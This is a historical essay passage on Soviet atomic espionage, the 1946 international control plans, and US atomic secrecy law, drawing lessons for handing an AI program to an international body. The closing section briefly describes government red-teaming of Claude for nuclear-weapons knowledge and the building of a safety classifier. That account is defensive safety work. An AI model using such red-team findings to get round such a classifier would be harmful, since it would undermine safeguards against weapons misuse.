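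The first Soviet bomb used the American plutonium design that Fuchs had described. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Kurchatov showed the stolen material to very few people, so many of his scientists believed they had worked everything out for themselves.

In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers publicly claimed credit for the Soviet bomb. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, angry scientists responded by publishing the secret record of their work. They accepted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches but said it had left many questions for them to solve.

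One to two years seems a reasonable estimate of the time that espionage saved the Soviet program, but it depends on guessing how fast the program would have gone otherwise. The estimate would be a poor guide to the damage from a leak in an AI program. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions for building a bomb, and it then needed four years and hundreds of thousands of workers to build one. A spy who copied model weights would give away the finished product, and a state with enough chips could use it almost at once.

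### The American spies at Los Alamos

David Greenglass was an Army machinist who had joined the Young Communist League in 1938. He gave Gold sketches of bomb parts and a list of colleagues who might agree to spy. Gold's testimony led to Greenglass's arrest in June 1950. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, describes his material as less detailed than Fuchs's but an important confirmation of it. The FBI learned about Hall in the early 1950s, but the public did not until 1995, when the government released the Venona messages.

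The fourth known spy was Oscar Seborer, an Army technician from a family of communists. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him from declassified FBI files. He worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and helped monitor the first bomb test. In 1949 the commander of the Navy laboratory where he then worked recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the recommendation. Seborer left for Europe in 1951 and settled in Moscow. In 1955 the FBI learned from an informant that he had given the Soviet Union atomic secrets. Still, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Story of Oscar Seborer* calls Fuchs "by far, the most damaging spy" at the wartime laboratory.

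Nineteen members of the British mission worked at Los Alamos, and one of them, Fuchs, is known to have spied, a rate of about 5 percent. The laboratory's American staff peaked at between 2,000 and 5,000, depending on who is counted. Three of them are known to have spied, a rate of 0.06 to 0.15 percent. On these figures, the British rate was at least 35 times as high.

A single case, that of Fuchs, cannot support much of a conclusion. If the four known spies had been scattered at random among all the staff, the chance that at least one would be British would have been between 1.5 and 4 percent, which is low enough to be suggestive. But the British were nearly all scientists, while many of the Americans were technicians, clerks or machinists, who had less to offer Soviet intelligence, so it is fairer to compare scientists with scientists. If Los Alamos had 300 scientists with wide knowledge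 of the project, including the nineteen British, and two of the 300, Fuchs and Hall, were spies, the chance that at least one of the two would be British would be about 12 percent.

There may also be undiscovered spies. In 1951 the public knew of one American spy at Los Alamos, and the number did not reach three until 2019. The British number has stayed at one, although MI5 kept Fuchs's closest colleagues under surveillance for years after his arrest. Any undiscovered spies are therefore more likely to be American, which would narrow the gap. The calculation covers only Los Alamos, so it excludes Nunn May, who worked in Montreal, and Americans at other sites, such as the chemist Clarence Hiskey, who was suspected of spying but never charged (Pruitt, History.com).

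Vetting caught none of the known spies. Nunn May was exposed by a defector, Fuchs and Hall by careless Soviet use of codes, Greenglass by Gold's testimony, and Seborer by an informant among American communists. If an international AI body's security office finds nothing, the body should not assume that its staff are loyal.

### Pontecorvo

Pontecorvo left occupied France in 1940 and joined the Montreal laboratory in 1943. He worked on reactors in Canada, became a British citizen in 1948 and then moved to Harwell. In late summer 1950 he disappeared with his wife and three children, traveling through Sweden and Finland to the Soviet Union, where he continued to work as a physicist.

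It is not established that Pontecorvo spied before he left for the Soviet Union. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy admitted this but still ranked him the second most damaging of the four men it studied, because the Soviet Union now had his knowledge and talent. The physicist Frank Close, in *The divided life of Bruno Pontecorvo*, drew on MI5 papers that had supposedly been lost and believes he has explained the disappearance. He too calls Pontecorvo only a "possible spy".

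A defection can do much of the same damage as espionage, even if the person was loyal until the day he left. A state that joined an international AI body could recall its nationals or offer them better jobs at home, and they would take what they knew with them. Vetting would not prevent this because there might be nothing to find when they were hired.

### The political cost

The spy cases also damaged cooperation between the allies. The American, British and Canadian leaders already knew about the Canadian spy ring when they promised continued scientific exchange in November 1945. The public found out in February 1946, while Congress was considering Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill, which originally allowed some exchange of information with other countries. According to Brown, the news helped those who wanted to keep atomic secrets under military protection. It also hurt the American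 scientists campaigning for international control, because Nunn May's defense of his actions sounded much like their own arguments. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information", and the final Atomic Energy Act cut off most exchange with Britain.

The spy ring was probably not the only cause, since Groves and others had opposed sharing before anyone had heard of Gouzenko, and relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse. But the timing of its exposure helped the opponents of sharing, and Britain lost access partly because of a spy whom its own security service had cleared.

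The first Soviet test, in 1949, ended the American monopoly and gave Britain another chance. The British asked for full collaboration, including on weapons, and the three governments were still negotiating when Fuchs was arrested in February 1950. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time".

Brown thinks a joint program was already unlikely, since the United States had got what it most wanted from Britain in 1948. Fuchs may therefore have ended talks that would have failed anyway. Two later cases kept attention on espionage. Pontecorvo disappeared in 1950, and the British designed their inquiry into his case to avoid further damage to the nuclear talks. In 1951 Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, also defected.

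Supporters of transferring an AI program should expect a similar reaction. A spy scandal during ratification could strengthen opponents who had other reasons to object, and the state that vouched for the spy would probably lose more access than the damage the spy did would justify.

### Foreigners, ideology and vetting

One reading of these cases is that the foreign missions were the weak point. The Americans admitted Fuchs, the most damaging spy, on a British assurance that they did not check. On this view, an AI program should exclude foreigners, or at least keep them away from the weights and the main training methods.

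The other reading is that communist sympathy and poor vetting were the problem. Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass, Hall and Seborer all had communist beliefs or ties, and three of the five were Americans. Nunn May betrayed the country of his birth, as did the British spies who worked in government offices. The first important leak, of the British report of 1941, came from John Cairncross, a Briton spying in London. This was two years before the British mission went to America, so excluding foreigners from Los Alamos would not have stopped him.

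The second reading fits more of the cases, but it does not fully rule out the first, because the foreign missions made the vetting worse. MI5's doubts about Fuchs did not reach New Mexico, where he had access to the secrets. American investigators might also have wrongly cleared him, as they did some of their own citizens, but vetting him themselves would at least have given them a reason to look into his background.

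Secrecy among allies may also have encouraged some of the spying. Dick White, who later headed MI5, thought Fuchs was angry that Britain and America were withholding vital information from an ally fighting the same enemy. An international body that admitted rival powers would remove this motive for the scientists of its member states, but not for anyone who sympathized with a state left outside.

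## The 1946 plans for an international atomic authority

The American plans of 1946 are the closest precedent for handing over a whole secret program, because they dealt with the plants, the secrets and the staff together. Although the plans never took effect, they are evidence of what well-informed officials thought a transfer would require, and the United Nations negotiations are evidence of how a rival might respond.

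The United States, Britain and Canada called for international control in November 1945. The next month the Soviet Union agreed that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets insisted that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto.

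In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to chair a committee on American policy. Its members included Groves, Bush and Conant, who had all played a part in the wartime limits on sharing with Britain. The committee gave the drafting to a board of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and three business executives. The board had unlimited access to the facts and finished in about seven weeks. Its work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

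### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that inspections could not enforce a ban on bombs if every state were free to develop atomic energy. Peaceful and military programs used the same processes through most stages, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. A single gaseous diffusion plant would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and the group expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

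The consultants also thought inspectors would fall behind technically. An inspector could not search for a factory that used a principle he had never heard of, and talented scientists would not want a job looking for other people's bad faith.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international agency own the dangerous activities and that everyone else be forbidden to engage in them. Inspectors would then not need to know why a state was mining uranium, because any mine opened by anyone but the agency would in itself be a "red light".

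The scheme depended on uranium, which the consultants considered indispensable for making bombs and which had few other uses at the time. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the specialized chip. But companies buy these chips for many ordinary purposes, so owning them could not be a warning sign the way owning a uranium mine would have been. An international AI body would have to limit the size of computing clusters and keep revising the limit as chips improved.

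### What the authority would control

The consultants called the agency the Atomic Development Authority and placed it under the United Nations. It would have a monopoly in three areas:

- **Raw materials.** It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and have the right to send geologists into any country to look for more.
- **Production plants.** It would build and run the reactors that made plutonium and the plants that enriched uranium, including the American ones at Hanford and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.
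- **Research on atomic explosives.** It would be the only body allowed to do this work, mainly so that no state could know more than it did about possible new weapons.

States and companies could do everything else under license, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually building power stations. The authority would lease them denatured fuel, which was uranium or plutonium mixed with a substance that made it unusable in a bomb until a fairly complex plant had removed the substance. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one such power station might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

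Because the authority would own the fuel, it would have a right to visit the reactors that used it, and its engineers could give advice while they checked for misuse. If it suspected a violation in a place it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state to grant access. An international AI body could get a similar right by keeping the model weights on its own servers and letting members use the models under license. It could then see how members used the models without inspecting their offices.

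The consultants admitted that the line between safe and dangerous work would move as the technology changed, and they wanted the authority to keep reviewing it. They did not settle whether the member states, the Security Council or the authority itself would approve a change to the line.

### The order of the transfer

The authority would take control of raw materials first, then industrial production, and finally explosives. Barnard and colleagues thought technical requirements fixed only the first step, because every later control depended on knowing where the uranium was. The authority could also start its own laboratories early and keep accounts of what the American plants produced.

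The rest of the timetable was left to negotiation. It covered the American raw materials, Oak Ridge and Hanford, the bombs, the undenatured bomb material and Los Alamos. Some of these would close, others would pass to the authority, and others would get counterparts abroad. The charter might require the authority to certify that it had raw materials under control before it took on anything else.

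Acheson's committee said in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making atomic bombs either when it proposed the plan or when the authority began work. Production would have to stop at some stage, but the American government would decide when, "in the light of all the facts of the world situation".

This order favored the United States. Other states would have to admit foreign geologists at the start, while the Americans would give up their bombs much later. The consultants acknowledged this advantage and used it to reassure American readers. If the effort collapsed at any stage of the transfer, they wrote, America would still be ahead in atomic weapons.

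### Which secrets to release, and when

The committee's letter described four points at which the United States would have to share information:

| When | What the United States would release | What it could still keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| During the UN talks and while national legislatures considered the plan | Theoretical and descriptive information needed to judge the proposals | Most of the unpublished science and nearly all the practical know-how |
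| When states had set up the authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge | Know-how and the construction of the bomb |
| When the authority was ready to begin industrial production | The technology and know-how for that work | The construction of the bomb |
| When the authority took over research on explosives | The construction of the bomb | Nothing the authority needed |

The schedule for sharing information depended on what the authority would need for its next task. If the authority began with uranium deposits, for example, every member would have to share what it knew about them. The consultants added that the information had to arrive early enough for the authority to plan and do its own research.

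The first release of information was the hardest to justify, because it would come before any control existed. Other governments could reject the plan or pull out, and keep what they had learned. But Barnard and colleagues thought there was no alternative, because the UN commission could not begin its work without this information. The delegates needed to understand atomic energy well enough to compare the American plan with others, and to recognize "that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld".

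The committee estimated that the disclosure might save as much as a year for a state that already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb within five years. It seriously doubted that any country other than Britain and Canada could manage such an intensive program, and it thought the disclosure would make little difference to a slower one.

Earlier work on declassification made it easier to judge what the United States would give up by sharing information with the UN delegates. In December 1945 seven scientists, including the wartime heads of the project's major laboratories, had sorted its secrets into three classes. They recommended releasing the first immediately and the second eventually, both in America's interest, and keeping the third secret unless there was effective international control. The consultants compared this list with what the delegates would need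 to know. Much of that information was already public or due for immediate release, and the rest amounted to about a third of the second class. The negotiators would therefore disclose only information that the scientists had recommended releasing.

A government could prepare an AI program in the same way by sorting its findings before talks began. The negotiators might need to know how much computing power the program used and how its models performed on tests of dangerous capabilities. The international body could receive research results once it existed and training methods when it was ready to train models. It would probably get the weights last, because leaked weights would do the most harm. But test results can also help a rival by showing which lines of research are worth pursuing.

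The planners could not have known that Fuchs had already described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact. Moscow therefore had much of the information that the United States meant to release last, and the schedule would mainly have delayed access for the authority's other members. A government planning to transfer an AI program should expect that rivals have already stolen some of its secrets, and withholding those secrets from the new body might harm the body more than the rivals.

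The consultants warned that too much caution could prevent the authority "from ever coming to life". They were willing to release knowledge because they expected the American lead to depend less and less on secrecy. If the plan failed, the United States would still have its plants and stockpiles. In an AI transfer, chips and data centers could provide the same fallback, but only while the host state had more of them than its rivals.

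### Spreading the plants among countries

In 1946 all the important atomic plants were in the United States. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that other countries had no protection except America's peaceful intentions or secret programs of their own. They proposed that the international authority build similar plants and stockpiles in other countries until there was a strategic balance.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* says that the authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in, and that a UN guard would be "little more than a token". Protection would come from the plants in other countries. If one state seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones and could respond. The report estimates that the seized plants would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to affect a war. To give the other states more time, the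 authority would keep stockpiles small, denature what it could and choose plant designs that were hard to convert.

The strategic balance would also have determined who got the electricity. Plutonium reactors would produce power as a by-product, and the authority would have to choose the host countries on strategic grounds, even if others needed the power more. Each host could choose the site within its borders and would control how the power was distributed. Licensed power stations were less dangerous, so the authority could allocate them by competitive bidding.

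One weakness was that the plan would have put bomb-making capacity in countries that had none, so if the authority broke down, the world might have had several atomic powers sooner than otherwise. The consultants accepted this because they expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway. The balance was also meant for the major powers, and a small country without a plant would still have depended on the others.

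The year of warning existed because a seized plant made only the material for bombs. But a state that seized an AI data center that held a model's weights could start using the model almost immediately.

### Recruiting the staff

The consultants wanted an international staff and gave "much weight to geographical and national distribution", but their main concern was the quality of the staff. They thought a purely policing agency would attract the sort of man who had joined the prohibition squads, which enforced the American ban on alcohol. An agency that also developed power and medical uses would offer a career in a growing field, as the airlines did. This was one reason for combining development with control, since the same people could do research and recognize suspicious activity in someone else's laboratory.

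They said much less about loyalty. Their discussion of personnel covers recruitment but not how the authority would vet its staff, what it would do about conflicting obligations to a home government, or whether Americans at Los Alamos would agree to work for it. They may have considered these questions premature, since they left most of the organization to international negotiation. But Nunn May was arrested that same month, so the problem was no longer theoretical. Vetting would have been especially difficult because some staff would have come from the Soviet Union and the authority would eventually have done research on bombs.

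### Baruch's version

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the American plan. Baruch worried that the published report would limit him, but after several months of discussion he adopted most of it. He presented the plan to the UN commission on June 14, and began by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*).

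Baruch's most important change to the plan from Lilienthal's board was to add punishment for violations. The board had deliberately left out enforcement because it did not want to suggest that America distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violations, which included illegally possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and interfering with the authority's work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto sanctions. Baruch wanted to remove that right in atomic matters only: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, he thought a simple majority should decide.

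Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. His estimate was a little more pessimistic than the consultants', partly because he was counting the time to a single bomb and they were counting the time to a useful number of bombs. He also said the public had overestimated denaturing as a safeguard.

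Baruch was more explicit than Acheson's committee about when the United States would give up its bombs. It would stop making them, dispose of the existing ones and share its full know-how only when the control system was operating effectively and the penalties were in place. He also made the American contribution "subject of course to our constitutional processes", and Congress was then working on the Atomic Energy Act, which cut off most exchange of atomic information, even with Britain.

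The veto change probably would not have made much practical difference. If a great power had seized a plant, the others would have had to threaten war to make it return the plant, and they could have done that without a Security Council vote. But the change gave the Soviet Union a strong objection, because the Soviets had insisted six months earlier that the commission answer to the Security Council, and most UN members were closer to the United States.

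### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 by proposing a treaty under which states would promise not to use atomic weapons, forbid anyone to make or keep them, and destroy all existing ones within three months, as the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported to Canberra that day. According to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, each state would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations. The commission would meanwhile set up one committee to arrange an exchange of information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials, and another to work on policing and sanctions.

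The Soviet plan had the opposite bias to the American one. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have lost its weapons within three months, while the means of checking on other countries were still under discussion. The Soviet Union would also have gained access to industrial information that the Americans wanted to withhold until the authority needed it.

At the same meeting, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico supported Baruch's approach. Canada suggested that the members not worry too much about procedure until they had agreed on other matters, which might have postponed the quarrel over the veto. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, later attacked the Soviet plan on its merits. According to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal*, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed the 1925 ban on gas and bacteriological warfare, yet all the major states had kept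 researching those weapons and had large stocks during the war.

Gromyko defended his order of events in July, saying that making atomic weapons could not be reconciled with using atomic energy only for peaceful purposes (*Russian Plan for Control Convention*). *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he also said the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated" and that only cooperation between states could guarantee peace. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it was partly meant to obscure the basic issue of inspection.

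The United States continued to make bombs and tested two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that July, while the commission was in session. Baruch's plan allowed production until controls were working, but the tests and continued production made it easier for Gromyko to argue that the Americans were asking others to give up what they were still building themselves.

### The vote

The Soviet position changed slightly in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who was in New York. On October 12 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the delegation, warned Molotov and Beria that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved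 Molotov's proposal for permanent "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system, where the Soviet veto would presumably still apply.

By then Baruch also faced criticism at home. Henry Wallace, whom Truman had just dismissed as Secretary of Commerce, blamed the deadlock on Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance, according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Baruch said that Wallace had misrepresented the plan.

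On December 30, the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. Some histories date the vote to December 31, probably because the letter sending the report to the UN Security Council has that date. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Council, and in March 1947 the Council asked the commission for another report. The talks continued into 1948 with little hope of success.

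### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the failure is the American terms. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory, put its uranium under foreign control and stop its own bomb program, while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied that the system worked. The first step, a geological survey, would have been especially harmful to Moscow because it would have revealed that the Soviet program was desperately short of uranium. The Department of Energy's historians write that American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the authority or the staged transfer. The officials feared Soviet troops in Europe at a time when most American forces were going home.

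The other explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan with real inspection. He had ordered a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that the Russians would not accept inspection even if America stopped making bombs. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

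The second explanation seems stronger to me as an account of why no agreement was possible, but the evidence for it is imperfect. 

Sobolev's words come from an American aide's record of a private talk, and Gromyko was recalling events long past. Gromyko also said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", which supports the first explanation. Still, the Soviet bomb program was under way before the Americans had offered any terms, and Stalin's later statements in favor of inspection came after an adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked bad. A fairer American timetable would probably not have prevented a Soviet refusal, though it would have made one more embarrassing for Moscow.

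Nobody tested this, because the United States never offered to stop production or destroy some bombs early in return for access to Soviet territory. A state that led in AI could make a smaller offer, such as pausing a training run while inspectors visited data centers on both sides. If the other side refused, it could resume training, having lost some time but not its lead. The 1946 talks give little reason to think this would persuade a government determined to have its own program, but the offer would show other states which side was unwilling to be inspected.

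## American atomic secrecy law from 1946 to the testing of AI models

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, less than nine months after he promised to continue scientific exchange with Britain and Canada. Britain did not regain access to weapon designs until 1958. The law, as amended, is still in force and now affects who may see the results when government testers ask an AI model about nuclear weapons.

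### The 1946 Act

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined restricted data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Data left the category only when the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national security. The definition had no exception for data from an ally, so it apparently also covered British discoveries in American files.

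The Act barred any exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. The failure of the Baruch Plan made such a declaration unlikely. For weapon data, the Act relied on criminal penalties. Someone who disclosed restricted data to give a foreign nation an advantage could go to prison for twenty years, and someone who disclosed it to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it. The Act also banned exporting fissionable material or taking part, even indirectly, in producing it abroad.

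A clause in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let later international arrangements override the Act. It did not protect the Quebec Agreement, the 1944 deal between Roosevelt and Churchill, or Truman's promise of November 1945, because all three were older than the Act.

Most of the legislators who voted for the Act knew nothing of the wartime agreements, so they could not take account of what had been promised. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in January 1948 that the wartime program had run under "mysterious under-cover arrangements of no definable status", and that he was happy the committee's members now knew the American position, which they had not known before (Lovett, 1948, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*). Churchill later told the House of Commons that Senator McMahon, the Act's sponsor, had said there would have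 been no such Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. McMahon may have said this out of politeness to a guest, since Congress had tightened his bill after the Canadian spy ring became public.

If a legislature wrote an AI secrecy law while its government was negotiating a transfer, it could avoid the problem of 1946 by exempting existing agreements by name, but only if the government had disclosed them.

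### The 1948 understanding

By late 1947 the United States needed more uranium, of which Britain had a stockpile of about 3,200 tons, and wanted to end the British veto over the use of the bomb. Britain wanted information, but American officials disagreed about whether the Act allowed them to offer any.

The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) record their argument on November 24. Vannevar Bush thought the British requests might count as requests for basic scientific information, because the Act also told the commission to encourage the free interchange of scientific ideas. Herbert Marks, the commission's lawyer, replied that Congress had written that clause mainly to guide declassification, not to authorize secret exchanges with allies. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, was willing to argue that any exchange benefiting the United States promoted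 "national security", the Act's main objective. Lovett said the State Department had been willing to seek a change in the law, but could work with the existing one if everyone agreed on its meaning. He also feared a debate in Congress, where some members wanted to tie aid for Europe to uranium.

The officials settled on a broad reading. This led in January 1948 to a "modus vivendi", an interim arrangement that the Combined Policy Committee recorded in its minutes. The State Department's lawyers advised that the arrangement did not need the Senate's approval.

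Britain gave up uranium and its veto, but did not have to show that it had made progress of its own or that its security was good. The United States would get the Belgian Congo's entire uranium output for two years and most of the British stockpile above a minimum working reserve. The British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any uranium, and went home midway through the talks to persuade their superiors to allow it.

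In return, the two sides would exchange information on a list of subjects when this promoted American national security. The eighth subject, according to the State Department, was the design of natural-uranium reactors "in which the power generated is not wasted". Lovett assured the Joint Committee, "We stand to learn more than we give", though he was trying to win over legislators wary of sharing anything.

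This arrangement gave officials no new legal authority, so it worked only as long as they agreed on what the Act allowed. In July 1948 members of the commission's staff returned from England convinced that Britain's plutonium program was meant to produce weapons. State Department minutes show that the commission asked for a meeting on whether this should affect future cooperation. The chairman of the American group replied that nobody had raised plutonium production in the winter talks, and that the Americans had not assumed Britain would refrain from making weapons. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, links the breakdown of cooperation to a dispute over a visit to Britain by Cyril Smith, an American metallurgist who was due to discuss plutonium there.

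During the talks, the newspaper report *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* described a December 1949 draft under which the three countries would share research secrets but only the United States would make bombs. The talks were still under way when Fuchs was arrested.

### How Congress reopened the exchange

Congress first loosened the Act in October 1951. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) let the commission share certain restricted data with other nations after a presidential determination and notice to the Joint Committee.

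The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 Act and allowed two kinds of sharing, according to the text and notes of the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*. Any country that signed a formal agreement could receive data on civilian subjects, including reactors and the production of enriched uranium and plutonium. The Defense Department could also give an ally information for defense plans, for training in the use of atomic weapons and defense against them, and for judging what an enemy's weapons could do. The ally had to be making "substantial and material contributions" to the common defense, as Britain was. But Congress still prohibited the release of important information on the design or manufacture of a bomb's nuclear parts, so Britain could not learn how the Americans built their weapons.

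In October 1957, President Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, issued a Declaration of Common Purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), Eisenhower promised in it to ask Congress to amend the Act so that the two countries could cooperate. Roosevelt had promised the cooperation itself, without asking Congress. The amendment Eisenhower sought became law on July 2, 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defense Agreement the next day.

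The amendment allowed the United States to exchange weapon designs with a nation that needed the information to improve its weapons and had already made "substantial progress" in developing them. The Joint Committee explained that the nation had to be able to make a variety of weapons in its own laboratories and factories, and that a few tests would not be enough. Britain qualified because it had been building atomic bombs for several years and had recently tested hydrogen bombs.

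The exclusion of 1946 was meant to keep the bomb from spreading, but under this condition Britain could end it only by building bombs. By the time Britain qualified, the American secrets were worth less to it than they would have been in 1946. An international AI body could not use a similar rule for its members, because most of them would have no frontier program of their own and would never qualify.

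American and British weapon designers met in Washington in late August 1958 and again in New Mexico in September. The Americans reportedly described nine weapons and the British seven, so each could compare its solutions with the other's. The United States later sold Britain a submarine reactor and its fuel.

The governments have amended the agreement many times since then. The part that covers transfers of nuclear material and equipment used to have an end date, most recently December 31, 2024. The latest amendment removed that date, as IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) shows by comparing the old and new wording. President Biden wrote in his letter to Congress (White House, *House Document 118-156*, 2024) that the amendment made every provision indefinite. It also made clear that the two countries could exchange export-controlled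 technology and sensitive unclassified information along with classified atomic data. An AI transfer agreement would need a similar clause.

### Who decides today

Restricted Data can go to another state only under an "agreement for cooperation". For military data, the U.S. Code's *Effect of international arrangements* and the sections that follow it set out these steps:

1. The secretary of energy or the secretary of defense submits the proposed agreement to the president. The agreement must state its scope and duration, and the other state must guarantee that it will not pass Restricted Data on without American consent.
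2. The president approves the text and determines in writing that it will promote American security and will not create an unreasonable risk to it.
3. Congress has sixty days of continuous session to review the agreement. The foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses receive it. Congress can stop the agreement only by enacting a joint resolution against it, which the president could veto.
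4. Before officials release particular information, the secretaries of defense and energy must jointly determine that doing so is safe and useful. If they disagree, the president decides. For information on military plans and training, the president also has fifteen days to overrule them.

The 2024 amendment took about seven months, although it was between close allies, had little opposition, and changed an agreement that was already 66 years old. The two secretaries sent their joint memorandum on April 19, and Biden (2024) approved the amendment on July 16 in *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*. The governments signed it on July 25, Congress received the text four days later, and it took effect on November 14.

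Britain was the only foreign state with access to American naval reactor secrets until 2022, when Australia began receiving Restricted Data on submarine reactors under AUKUS, a security partnership among the three countries. A second agreement, in force since January 2025, also permits transfers of reactors and nuclear material, and has an appendix on information, physical and personnel security. The Quebec Agreement had no comparable provisions. Australia could receive the reactor data without having nuclear weapons because the "substantial progress" condition applies only to weapon data.

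### Whether an international organization could qualify

The law treats different kinds of Restricted Data differently:

| Type of data | Who can receive it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian reactors, enrichment, safety | Another nation | No weapon designs |
| Military plans, training, delivery systems | Another nation, or a regional defense organization that includes the United States | Substantial contributions to the common defense |
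| Weapon design | Another nation | The same, plus substantial progress on its own weapons |
| Military reactors | Another nation | Substantial contributions to the common defense |
| Treaty verification, control of warheads and fissile material | Another nation | Must promote the security of both countries |

NATO qualifies for the second row only. An international AI body with members from several blocs would not be a regional defense organization, so it could not receive military data under these rules. A member with an agreement could not pass the data on to it either, because each recipient has promised not to do that.

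The "International Atomic Pool" section of U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024), the current consolidated text, lets the president arrange nonmilitary cooperation with a group of nations. That might allow an international body to receive data on reactors, but not on weapons.

A treaty could do more, because any treaty or congressionally approved agreement made after August 1954 overrides conflicting parts of the Act. Congress also seems to have had international control in mind. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* restricts exchanges only until an international arrangement has established "effective and enforceable" safeguards, and its *Purpose of chapter* (2023) mentions agreements with "groups of nations" for the control of atomic weapons. An international body could therefore qualify, but only if the Senate approved the treaty or both houses approved the agreement. An ordinary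 agreement for cooperation is easier to put in place, because it takes effect if Congress does nothing.

The other way to share the data is to declassify it, but that would release it to everyone, including states outside the body. The energy and defense departments can also move some weapon data from Restricted Data into ordinary defense information, which more American soldiers and officials can use. This would not help an international body, because the data still could not go to another nation without an agreement.

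The nuclear secrecy rules would apply directly only to the part of an AI program that involved nuclear weapons, so most of the program's secrets would not be Restricted Data. Other information is classified mainly under presidential orders, so a president who wanted a transfer could release much of it without asking Congress. But Congress could pass a similar law for AI, and the history of the 1946 Act suggests that it might do so after a spy scandal, before many of its members knew what the government had promised.

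### Testing AI models for nuclear knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic in April 2024 to test whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear bomb. That October, Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported the NNSA tests in November. Firstpost reported that Anthropic did not publish any findings from them because of the nature of the work.

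The two sides then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Because the prompts were artificial, the NNSA did not have to reveal secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations.

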